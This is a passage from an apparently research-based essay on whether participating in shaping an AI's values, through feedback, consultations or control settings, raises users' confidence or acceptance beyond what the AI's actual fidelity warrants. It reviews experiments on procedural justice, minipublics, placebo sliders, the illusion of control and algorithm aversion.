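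If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, correcting an AI should lower confidence most when people hold clear rules and least when they hold broad principles. Researchers could test this with actual value judgements. Until they do, the text experiments are only a rough guide, because people care little whether "empire" or "century" is the better clue to a passage's subject. They may be much less willing to adjust their views on medical confidentiality to suit an AI.

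Error salience is also most relevant to people who rate or correct an AI's answers. Someone who moves a slider, writes principles or gives an interview may see no mistakes while doing so, and then has none to remember. The experiments also required people to review every case, whereas most chatbot users press the thumbs-down button only when an answer has already bothered them. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary feedback may affect trust differently.

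### When input seems to change nothing

People can think poorly of an AI's present performance and still expect their corrections to improve it. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) measured both opinions in *No Explainability without Accountability*. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's emails about hockey and baseball, and reviewed 20 that an AI had already sorted. Some gave it no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its choices, and some told it which three words in each email should count most. About half of each group also saw the words the AI had relied on. The researchers promised to use the feedback after the last email but did not update the AI during the study.

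In the first experiment, 178 people worked with a weak AI that was right about 76% of the time. Those who gave feedback were less frustrated and trusted the AI more than those who could not. But people who suggested words had a lower opinion of its ability to tell the two sports apart than people who gave no feedback. These findings could both be true if participants thought the current version was poor but expected their suggestions to improve the next one. Of those who suggested words, 76% expected the AI to do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who corrected its choices.

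Even among people who gave no feedback, 47% expected the AI to improve. Some explained that such programs learn from their own mistakes. This AI did not, so their expectation was false, and it did not come from giving feedback.

The second experiment had 180 new participants and used an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Feedback no longer reduced frustration, which was already low. People who had to suggest words without seeing the AI's own choices trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no words. Asking for detailed help can therefore lower trust in a system that works well, perhaps because users wonder why it needs the help.

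When Smith-Renner and colleagues later added the participants' suggested words to both AIs, the weak AI's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2%, but the strong one's rose only from 94.4% to 95.8%. Participants had expected about the same improvement from each, with average ratings of 5.2 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". These averages are only about one point above the midpoint, so they do not show that people expected too much, but they do suggest that people could not tell how much their help would improve each AI.

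That leaves room for the inflation view. A teacher who corrects her homework assistant on Monday may think badly of Monday's version but assume that the correction has fixed Tuesday's. If it fixed less than she thinks and she stops checking, she will be overconfident, even though correcting the assistant helped her remember its errors.

A user who keeps checking may be disappointed. Honeycutt and colleagues cite *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) for the finding that people who see no meaningful result from their feedback can become more frustrated than if they had no way to give any. People can react similarly when a human decision-maker asks for their views and then ignores what they say. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* compared three systems for sorting documents into topics. Users' biggest complaint was slow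 updates, and their second was that a system did not follow their input.

Frustration does not always lower confidence, and a lack of improvement does not always lower trust. In the 2020 face-detection study, Honeycutt and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between people whose AI improved and people whose AI stayed the same or got worse. Participants saw new images in every round, so they could not catch the AI repeating a mistake they had already fixed. A user whose assistant recommends chicken again the day after she corrected it has much clearer evidence that her correction had no effect.

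Most people who help specify an AI's values will not get such clear evidence. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) points out that in active learning, the person who supplies the labels isn't told what effect those labels have. Someone who ranks answers in a public consultation is in a similar position. If her rankings change nothing, she may never find out, so she avoids the frustration but keeps any false confidence she had.

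## The case that a say in the process earns acceptance

If 60 of 100 participants want blunt medical advice from a chatbot and the company makes that the default, one of the other 40 might still say, "I'd have preferred gentle advice, but they asked all of us and counted fairly." She isn't wrong about anything, and she could give a low, accurate estimate if a researcher asked how often the chatbot's advice would suit her.

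People who hold the third view think participation mainly produces this kind of acceptance. A company whose users disagree with one another cannot win everyone's support through fidelity alone. It has to give the people who lose out another reason to accept the result, such as the fair hearing that courts and democracies have long relied on.

The argument works best for systems that many people share. If a vegetarian's own custom instructions forbid meat and her assistant suggests roast chicken, it has made a mistake rather than a compromise with other people's wishes, so a fair process gives her no reason to accept the mistake.

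### Why people value a hearing

Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied it through legal disputes. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), they distinguished control over the verdict from control over the process, meaning the evidence and arguments that the judge hears. People tended to think a procedure was fairer when the two sides could present their own cases, even though someone else made the decision.

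Thibaut and Walker's explanation was instrumental. They argued that people want to put their case because it improves their chances of a good result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also value the respect a judge shows by listening, even if it doesn't change the verdict. Lind and Tyler also concluded that fair procedures affect people's opinion of an authority more strongly than their opinion of its particular decisions. If the same holds for AI, a consultation should improve people's opinion of the company more than their opinion of the chatbot's answers.

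The two reasons are hard to separate in ordinary life, because anyone who speaks before a decision may hope to change it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) separated them in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* by varying whether and when students could comment on a work target set by an experimenter. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some gave it only after hearing that the choice was final, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who never spoke did.

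The students who spoke after the target was set knew that their opinions would change nothing, but they still gave higher fairness ratings than the students who had no say. Hope of influence cannot explain that difference, so respect probably does. Speaking beforehand raised the ratings further, which suggests that people care about influence too. Sham participation depends on people believing they have influence, but a hearing can make a procedure seem fairer without deceiving anyone about its effect. Even students who thought the procedure fair might have thought the target badly chosen.

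### Two kinds of trust

An experiment on science communication comes closer to separating acceptance from confidence. Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller (2025), in *From participation to trust?*, varied how much 725 people took part in designing an article, then measured their opinions of a scientist and the message. Active participants rated the scientist higher on benevolence and integrity but not on expertise, and they did not find the message more credible.

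This is some evidence against the inflation view, under which we would expect people who helped make an article to find it more believable. It fits Pelled's experiments, in which people who assembled a paragraph about sunscreen or flossing did not consistently think better of the text. A company that consults its users might also seem kinder and more honest to them without its AI seeming any more accurate.

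The split may not carry over neatly to values, however. A scientist's kindness is almost no evidence that they understand biology, so readers have little reason to infer expertise from it. But if a company is kind, that is some evidence that it will try to build an AI that respects its users' wishes. A nurse who decides that a company cares about her views may naturally conclude that its chatbot shares them. An experiment on scientific articles can't show how often people would make that inference.

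Most of the effects that Momme and colleagues found also varied with people's prior interest in participating. Just knowing that others had taken part made people more willing to trust the scientist, so a consultation could affect users who had no part in it.

Other research on public involvement in science points the same way, though less directly. Momme, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) found that people regard citizen science, in which members of the public help with research, as benevolent and socially responsible, but also as a challenge to usual ideas about scientific expertise. A conference paper, *Bringing Science Closer to Build Trust in Participatory Science Communication* (2026), calls the evidence that participation builds trust "scarce and mixed". In its experiment, 1,442 people read descriptions of scientists. Trust did not differ significantly between scientists who engaged with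 the public and those who engaged only with other scientists. Presenting the research as applicable instead of theoretical raised the scientist's perceived expertise slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations. An interview about values that works through concrete cases might similarly raise confidence in an AI by making it seem useful, whether or not people feel heard.

Taking part in policymaking can raise trust as well. *Participation Builds Trust, Not Framing* (Goes, Thépaut and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest rise in trust among people who gave their views on trade-offs in a national energy policy, however the researchers framed the issue. The researchers suggest that the invitation itself made the process seem fairer and more benevolent. But both groups they compared took part, so the rise could have come from something else in the exercise, such as learning about the policy.

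### Accepting a decision one opposed

The third view also needs evidence that people will accept results they know they dislike. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each then read about an imaginary decision that went against their answer. In some versions, the question had first gone to a minipublic, a group of randomly selected citizens who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make a recommendation.

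When the minipublic had recommended what the state eventually did, readers rated the process 0.96 points fairer on a scale from 0 to 10 than readers whose version had no minipublic. They were also 0.58 points more willing to accept the decision. Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament had larger effects, raising fairness ratings by 1.47 points and willingness to accept the decision by 1.15 points.

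These readers knew they had lost, so they cannot have accepted the decision because they mistook it for the one they wanted. Some may have changed their minds on learning that a group of well-informed citizens disagreed with them, but that would not be a mistake about the decision either. This is good evidence that acceptance can rise without people falsely believing that a decision matches their views, although the minipublic raised acceptance by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The readers had not sat on a minipublic themselves, just as the great majority of a chatbot's users never join a consultation about it.

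It is less clear which procedures people would accept for an AI. An online survey of 1,000 Americans, designed before ChatGPT's release, described powerful future AIs and compared five ways of choosing their instructions. Letting the company decide was very unpopular, especially when people were asked which AI they would trust. Basing the instructions on users' own values was popular for a personal assistant but less so for an AI that advises a government. The most popular instruction overall was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and choose what it believed would be best for society.

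That last result complicates the case for a hearing, because an AI could follow the instruction without consulting anybody. People who object to company control don't necessarily want a consultation instead. The wording may also have made the instruction more appealing, since few people would oppose "the best societal outcome" before having to define it. Respondents were told that the AI was very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions, so the survey measured which instructions they preferred, not whether they expected a real AI to obey them.

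### Voice as a way of pacifying people

If people become more accepting after a hearing that changes nothing, then anyone with power can hold hearings to avoid giving any of it up. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, made this complaint about American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, after advising the federal government on citizen participation. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result:

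| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's description |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation: officials set out to "educate" or "cure" people |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism: people can hear, speak or advise, but officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power: people can negotiate, or hold most or all of the power to decide |

One of her examples resembles overconfidence in an AI. Officials asked residents to sign a proposal for a neighbourhood centre that would bring doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists under one roof. The residents signed, and proudly told their neighbours that they had helped create it. They realised only after it opened that the centre merely referred people to the same agencies across town. Signing had made them feel like authors of the centre without informing them about what it would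 do.

Officials can also limit people's influence by choosing the questions. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists without knowing their other options. She suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Likewise, an AI company that asks users to choose between a warm and a formal tone may record their preferences accurately but never learn that they would rather discuss how the chatbot handles their private information.

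Arnstein calls consultation a sham when officials offer nothing beyond it, because people have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Her use of the word is harsher than in a sham experiment, where input certainly has no effect. A company might sincerely follow most of a consultation's recommendations and still belong on a middle rung of her ladder, because it remains free to refuse them. She also admits that the ladder is a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder ranks power, so it is a poor guide to overconfidence. A user with complete control over her assistant's instructions would be near the top, but she could still be badly wrong about how well it follows them.

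Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn AI developers against "participation-washing", the use of participation to make a project look more democratic than it is. They note that designers have sometimes used participatory methods because they expected the public to resist a product. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system through their clicks and data, often without pay or consent. Participation as consultation consists of short projects such as workshops, and participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) likens this progression to Arnstein's ladder and says that in the last form, communities help decide whether developers should build a model at all. Few people who write custom instructions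 or press a thumbs-down button have any say in that decision.

### What happens when people notice

Consultation that can't change a decision makes people more accepting of it only while they believe their input counts. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes an experiment by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse in which a person secretly working with the researchers divided $20 with each participant and always kept $17. Compared with participants who had no say, those who had a chance to speak before he divided the money thought he was less fair and were less satisfied with their $3.

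This seems to contradict Lind, Kanfer and Earley, where students who spoke too late to influence the target still thought better of the procedure. The results probably differ because those students knew the target was final, while the people in the money game could hope to change the split, and because the man who ignored them profited from doing so. An AI company that invites suggestions before a decision, and saves money by ignoring them, looks more like the man with the $20.

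Van Dijk and Lefevere tested for the same danger in an online experiment in Belgium. Their 3,102 respondents read a newspaper-style article about how the Flemish government had spent €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. The table compares their results with Germann and colleagues' findings from Ireland. Each figure is the change in average rating compared with a decision made without a minipublic.

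| Experiment | Government's or voters' response | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (scale of 1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Belgium (scale of 1 to 7) | Recommendations rejected | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Ireland (scale of 0 to 10) | Recommendation followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland (scale of 0 to 10) | Recommendation rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |

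The Belgian government would have done better not to consult a minipublic than to consult one and reject its recommendation. Trust in the government also fell by about a quarter of a point. In Ireland, rejecting the recommendation did no detectable harm, and people still thought the process somewhat fairer than one with no minipublic. Irish readers may have minded the rejection less because their country has held several well-known citizens' assemblies and has not adopted all of their proposals, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

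Defenders of the third view can reply that all this counts only against consultation without real influence. In both experiments, people became more accepting when the authorities followed the citizens' advice, which supports this reply. The reply is weaker for partial influence. When the Belgian government adopted one of the two recommendations, support was slightly lower than with no minipublic, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat that finding as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is common. In an OECD review they cite, about half of the 55 minipublics had only some of their recommendations carried out.

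The researchers in these experiments told people what the authorities had done with the advice. Participants in an AI consultation may never find out, so they could go on accepting the result because of a false belief about how their advice was used.

### When acceptance is warranted

Whether a participant has good reason to accept an AI's values depends on the process itself as well as on how it felt to her. Katie Shilton, a University of Maryland professor interviewed in UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), says developers can control whether AI is trustworthy but not whether people trust it. She considers participation an important part of making it trustworthy.

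Her acceptance is hard to justify unless the participants had real influence as a group, so that different answers from them would have produced a different AI. Her own answers need not have changed anything. In a consultation of 1,000 people, one person's answers rarely will, just as one vote rarely decides an election. Hearing people after the decision has been made, as in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, can show respect, but it gives them little reason to regard the result as partly theirs.

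The company also has to combine the answers fairly, and average fidelity doesn't show whether it has. Suppose 100 participants answer ten questions and split 60 to 40 on each. If the company always follows the majority, the AI will match participants on an average of six questions. If different people lose each time, most participants will be close to that average. But if the same 40 people lose every time, the AI will match them on none of the questions and the other 60 on all ten. Those 40 have a much weaker reason to accept the outcome, even though the average is the same and everybody had an equal say.

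Participants also need a truthful account of the limits on their influence. If a company has already decided that its chatbot will never discuss certain subjects, it should say so before asking for opinions about them. It should also admit that training may not produce the behaviour that participants chose. Otherwise, someone may accept an AI because she mistakenly believes that her group's recommendations bind the company, when they are only advice.

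Finally, she needs a way to object later. A citizen who loses an election can campaign and vote again, which makes losing easier to accept. An AI's users run into cases that no consultation covered, and some will find that a rule they supported works badly in practice. If they couldn't reopen the question, the company would be treating the answers they gave in one afternoon as permanent consent.

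Even a process that meets all these conditions is little evidence of how often the AI will agree with a particular participant. Suppose two nurses take part in the same fair consultation, and the resulting chatbot agrees with each of them in 60 cases out of 100. Both say they accept it. The first expects it to agree with her in about 60 cases. The second expects 85, because she thinks that being heard means the chatbot must follow her values. Her acceptance may be as well founded as the first nurse's, but she is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

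Her reasoning has some basis. A company that asks people what they value probably has a better chance of respecting those values than one that never asks, so being consulted can justify some extra confidence. But it gives her no evidence about whether she was in the majority, and little about whether the training worked. She could learn more by giving the chatbot a few cases from her own ward and comparing its answers with hers.

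## Does feeling in control raise confidence when nothing has changed?

A user can turn down an assistant's warmth in a couple of seconds. If she then trusts the assistant more, her effort can hardly be the reason, but a feeling of control might be.

The three views of participation predict different effects of feeling in control. If participation inflates confidence, a user who has adjusted a setting should expect the assistant to do what she wants, even if the setting isn't connected to anything. If participation doesn't inflate confidence, she should judge the disconnected setting by its results. If people mainly want a say, feeling in control should make her happier with the assistant and more willing to use it, without changing how often she expects it to agree with her.

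### Choosing a lottery ticket

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had chosen their own lottery tickets were more reluctant to sell or exchange them than people who had received theirs at random. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so the choosers seemed to have an *illusion of control*, a mistaken feeling that choosing had improved their odds.

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm the effect but ended up doubting it. They point out that people may keep a ticket without thinking it will win. Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so some people may have liked the player they picked. Others may have feared regretting the sale if the ticket they had chosen won. As with the IKEA effect, people can be attached to a thing without believing it will perform well.

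Asking people directly about their chances doesn't entirely solve the problem, because choosers can give higher estimates even when choosing hasn't changed anyone's mind. For example, suppose 100 people are shown three tickets in a row, each equally likely to win. Seventy believe this, but 30 think the middle ticket has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If everyone can choose, those 30 take the middle ticket, and the 100 people's average estimate of their own chances is 38%. If the organisers hand out the tickets at random, most of the 30 get a ticket they think has a 25% chance, and the average is 33%.

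Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choice has any effect beyond this. In one, 794 people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how likely they felt they were to win. People who chose their numbers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. Choice made no detectable difference in six more lotteries, including some in which people bet money or didn't know the exact odds. Choosing a chocolate from several that looked identical also made no difference to how much people expected to like it. When 152 people could decide whether to choose their own chocolate, 69% preferred to leave it to chance.

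To check whether their questions were too crude to detect an illusion, the researchers compared a lottery in which every number had a 35% chance of winning with one in which the chances ranged from 10% to 60%. People did respond to control when it could help them. When the chances differed, those who chose their number bet an average of 25 cents and the others 20. When the chances were equal, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

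In four experiments that asked for a percentage, people who chose a box did give higher estimates of their chance of winning than people who were given one. For example, when one of three boxes held a dollar, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who chose their box and 32.1% among people who received one at random. But about four in five participants across these experiments gave exactly the correct probability, so a minority produced the difference.

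The last two experiments tested where that minority's beliefs came from. Before anyone had a box, 33% of people in one experiment and 26% in the other already thought that some boxes were likelier to win, although the researchers had told them that all had the same chance. If choosing creates an illusion, people should rate their favourite box more highly after choosing it. In the first of these experiments, the average rating for the favourite box was 39.9% among people who hadn't yet chosen and 38.4% among people who had. The difference could easily be chance, and an illusion would have made the second figure higher.

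The same pattern could mislead researchers who study AI, even if they assign people to groups at random. Suppose a company offers three assistants with different names but identical values, and lets a random half of its users choose among them. Some will guess from its name that "Sage" is wiser, pick it and report high confidence. The other half, who are assigned an assistant at random, will be less confident on average, but only because fewer of them got the one they already believed in.

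These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that merely picking something makes people overconfident. They are less relevant to a vegetarian who tells her assistant never to suggest meat, because she, unlike someone who picks the number four, has good reason to expect her instruction to work. Klusowski and colleagues also studied only choice, and they leave open whether more active involvement could create an illusion of control.

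### Sliders that do nothing

A slider on a social media feed is more like an AI's settings, because users expect it to work and can't easily check whether it does. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. A slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of posts but actually shuffled them raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

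*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect in an experiment with 762 Americans. Each participant browsed a Twitter feed for a minute and then rated it. Some had a working popularity slider, some had one that secretly shuffled the posts, and others had no slider. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. That difference was between people with the working slider and people who saw a shuffled feed with no slider, so the estimated effect of adding the fake slider was even smaller.

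Hsu and colleagues designed the experiment to test four reasons why a fake slider might please people:

| Possible reason | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people think the slider will improve the feed, so they see an improvement | People who use a slider feel more in control, and so more satisfied | A small increase in both |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with getting something they want | A button that only swaps the first two threads also raises satisfaction | No meaningful increase |
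| Sovereignty: people like having the option of control | People who have a slider but don't use it are also more satisfied | No increase |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied | People prefer a shuffled feed even without a slider | No increase |

The results fit expectations best among people who used the fake slider. Their estimated chance of giving a high rating for feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and their satisfaction rose by a similar amount. Only about 30% of people given either slider used it, which helps explain why the average effect was so small.

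The evidence for the expectations explanation is weaker than the table suggests, because people chose whether to use the slider. Those who already thought such settings worked were probably more inclined to try it. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as how much control people generally feel over their lives. But they deliberately didn't ask about expectations, because asking can change them. They therefore favour this explanation mainly because the other three failed.

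Low use may not fully explain the small effect either. In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, more than 60% of those who had a slider used it. Yet people with a working slider were no more satisfied on average than people without one. The sample was small, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Vaccaro and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their fake slider was useful. Their feed showed only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up different ones. In the later study, people could see more posts by scrolling. If so, part of the original one-point rise was a sensible response to a better feed.

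Neither result shows how accurately people thought the slider worked. Vaccaro and colleagues also observed that users often took responsibility when a feed didn't match their expectations, even if the control was working at random. This bears more directly on overconfidence, because someone who assumes she set a slider badly is ignoring good evidence that it is broken. A teacher whose homework assistant keeps writing whole essays may likewise decide that she worded her rule poorly. She might be right, but if the assistant can't follow the rule in any wording, she could rewrite it all term without losing confidence in the assistant.

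The wording of a setting can also mislead people. Hsu and colleagues describe earlier research in which Facebook users wrongly thought that turning off "ads based on data from partners" would stop the company from tracking them. This false belief about what the system would do is closer to overconfidence than satisfaction is, but it may have come from reading the label rather than from changing the setting.

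### What people expect after hearing about an AI

If a label alone can raise expectations, some of the confidence that seems to come from participation may come from what people are told about the system. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether a label has this effect in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They told people that an AI would help them with word puzzles when no AI was involved.

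In their first experiment, they analysed data from 255 people, who each unscrambled 20 words. Some were told that an AI would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, others were told that it would read their stress through a webcam, and the rest expected no help. Only the first description significantly raised people's expectations of how well they would do. People given that description also rated their performance more highly afterwards, although they did no better than anyone else.

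In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. This time the webcam story raised their expectations. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3, so the fictitious help made no real difference. But the story didn't make people overconfident about their scores. They underestimated themselves when they expected no help, and the story happened to bring their estimate close to the truth.

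Before using the fictitious AI, participants in the second experiment solved five puzzles that supposedly calibrated it, much like filling in a questionnaire so that an assistant can learn one's values. This may be part of why the webcam story worked better than before. However, the researchers also had each person compare both conditions, so we can't tell how much the false calibration contributed.

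People's expectations of AI can be hard to lower. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that an AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. They still expected to do better with it at telling similar letters apart. The main experiment had a final sample of only 64 people, but the researchers found the same optimism in an online study of 95. Hearing that an AI is involved can, it seems, raise expectations whatever else people hear about it.

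People can also treat a system's judgements differently when they are told that it understands them. Hsu and colleagues recount how, around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of the scores it had calculated. These users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users who saw low scores. Hsu and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people thought an "emotion meter" for their writing was accurate, although it moved at random. Neither group had helped specify what the system should value.

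A company that asks a nurse about her values will usually tell her that her answers will shape her assistant. To separate the effect of answering from the effect of being told this, researchers would need a comparison group that hears an equally impressive story but answers nothing. They could, for instance, tell a nurse in that group that the assistant has already learned her values from her past chats.

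Such stories don't always change people's judgments. In the 2026 face-detection experiment, believing that the AI was learning from feedback didn't detectably change how accurate people thought it was. Those participants could see whether each face was marked correctly, whereas people solving puzzles couldn't see how they would have done on the same puzzles without the AI. A description may matter more when people have little other evidence, as is often the case with an assistant's values.

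### Forecasts that people can adjust

Control most clearly affects whether people will use a system at all. Many people show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be less reluctant if they could change an algorithm's answers.

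Their participants used information about 20 American school students to predict how each had ranked on a standardised maths test, and earned more for better predictions. Most could choose between their own judgement and a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much people could alter the model's predictions if they chose to use it.

| Study | Changes allowed | People who chose the model |
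|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (288 people in a laboratory) | None | 32% |
| Study 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every prediction | 76% |
| Study 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| Study 2 (816 people online) | None | 47% |
| Study 2 | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Study 2 | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Study 2 | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

A change of two percentiles can't do much to fix a typical error of 17.5, yet the option to make one was almost as persuasive as the option to change predictions by ten. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount. They also wanted control over predictions made by another person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust the predictions by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

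In both main studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions and earned more than people who couldn't, because more of them used it. The model predicted better than most people did unaided, so letting people adjust it corrected their tendency to rely on it too little.

Greater use of an AI that makes value judgements won't necessarily help in the same way. A model can predict a student's test rank better than a forecaster can, but an assistant's fidelity is measured against the user's own verdict. If the assistant agrees with her in 60 cases out of 100, letting it decide them all saves her time but gives her the wrong result in 40 unless she corrects them.

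Later research supports the main finding, with some complications. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. People were again more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. Showing them how the model worked had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Some adjustments were useful. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions.

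In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) only partly reproduced the benefit of letting people change a model's predictions, which they call outcome control. They also tested process control, which gives people a say in how the model is built. People were more willing to use the model if they chose the type of algorithm, but not if they changed its inputs. Having both kinds of control worked no better than having one.

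Most ways of specifying an AI's values give users process control, because users contribute before the assistant answers. Filling in a questionnaire is perhaps most like changing the inputs, which made no difference in this study. The comparison is loose, since choosing which facts a model should consider is much less personal than telling it what you care about. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that interviewing people about their values will make them as willing to use an assistant as giving them a button to overrule it would.

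### Willingness to use a system and belief in its accuracy

In their first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in the model and how large they thought its errors were. They found no interesting differences between the groups. In the first study, the chance to make small changes more than doubled the number of people who chose the model but didn't noticeably change how good people thought it was.

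The third study, with 818 people, also measured satisfaction. For ten predictions, half the participants had to use the model's answers unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and the rest could change them freely. Before learning how well they had done, people who could change the answers were clearly more satisfied with their prediction process than those who could not. They were also slightly more confident that it had worked well, but that difference could have been due to chance. Those who could change the answers freely were no more satisfied than those who could adjust them only a little.

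Everyone then saw their results and chose a method for ten more predictions. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. At the end, those who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and gave lower estimates of its errors relative to their own.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that control can raise belief in a system's accuracy, but there are two reasons not to treat the increase as overconfidence. People who had to use the model unchanged made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had no chance to learn how hard the task was. The model was also better than most people at the task. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model alone by 18.2. Thinking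 more highly of the model relative to oneself therefore made people's beliefs more accurate.

The lottery experiments set a tighter limit on how much choice alone changes beliefs. In the first, the margin of error ruled out an advantage for choosers of more than 0.16 standard deviations, which is less than half the average IKEA effect after Pelled's correction for missing studies. By contrast, allowing people to make small changes to the model's forecasts raised the share who chose to use it by 21 to 44 percentage points. The effect on satisfaction varied more. It was clear when people could really adjust a forecast, but it nearly disappeared when Hsu and colleagues tested a fake slider on a larger sample.

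People's willingness to use the forecasting model is therefore a poor measure of their confidence in it, because a person can reasonably prefer a system that she can correct to an identical one that she can't. But she can still rely on it too much. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shared more personal information when they had finer control over who could see it. And in the second forecasting study, people who chose an adjustable model used only about half to two-thirds of the change they were allowed, even when the limit was two percentiles. A nurse might let an assistant draft her messages to patients' families because she can edit every one, and then edit very few, even if she knows that it often puts things differently from how she would.

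## Can people tell whether an AI follows their values?

A nurse who lets an AI assistant draft her messages to patients' families will sometimes read one and think, "I'd never say that." If she reliably notices such mismatches, any false confidence she gained from helping to set up the assistant should fade as she uses it, but otherwise it could last for years.

People seem fairly good at noticing large differences between an AI's values and their own. They are worse at noticing small ones, partly because they don't always know what their own values are.

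### An AI's portrait of 20 people

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to act like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about jobs, hobbies and family. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature. Afterwards, in a long interview, they judged what an AI had concluded about them from the chats.

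In a blind test during the interview, participants read four AI answers to each of five questions. They had written three of the questions themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" One answer drew on the person's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, and one on random values. The fourth took the opposite of the person's views. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

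| Basis of the AI's answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could clearly tell an answer based on their own values from one based on opposite values. However, the ratings mix values with style, because people in the pilot tests had judged both at once. An answer could therefore score well for using a person's slang.

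The AI also filled in the questionnaire as it thought each participant would. It matched the participant's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two rolls of a die land within one of each other 44% of the time, so 64% is less impressive than it sounds. Across the 19 values, the AI's scores correlated moderately with participants' own (about 0.58).

Participants then saw two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the AI's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better. If they had been guessing, 15 or more would have picked it only about 2% of the time, so as a group they could probably tell the difference. The five who preferred the AI's chart weren't necessarily wrong. One had misread some of the questions, and another thought Korean respondents like her tend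 to choose the middle of a scale.

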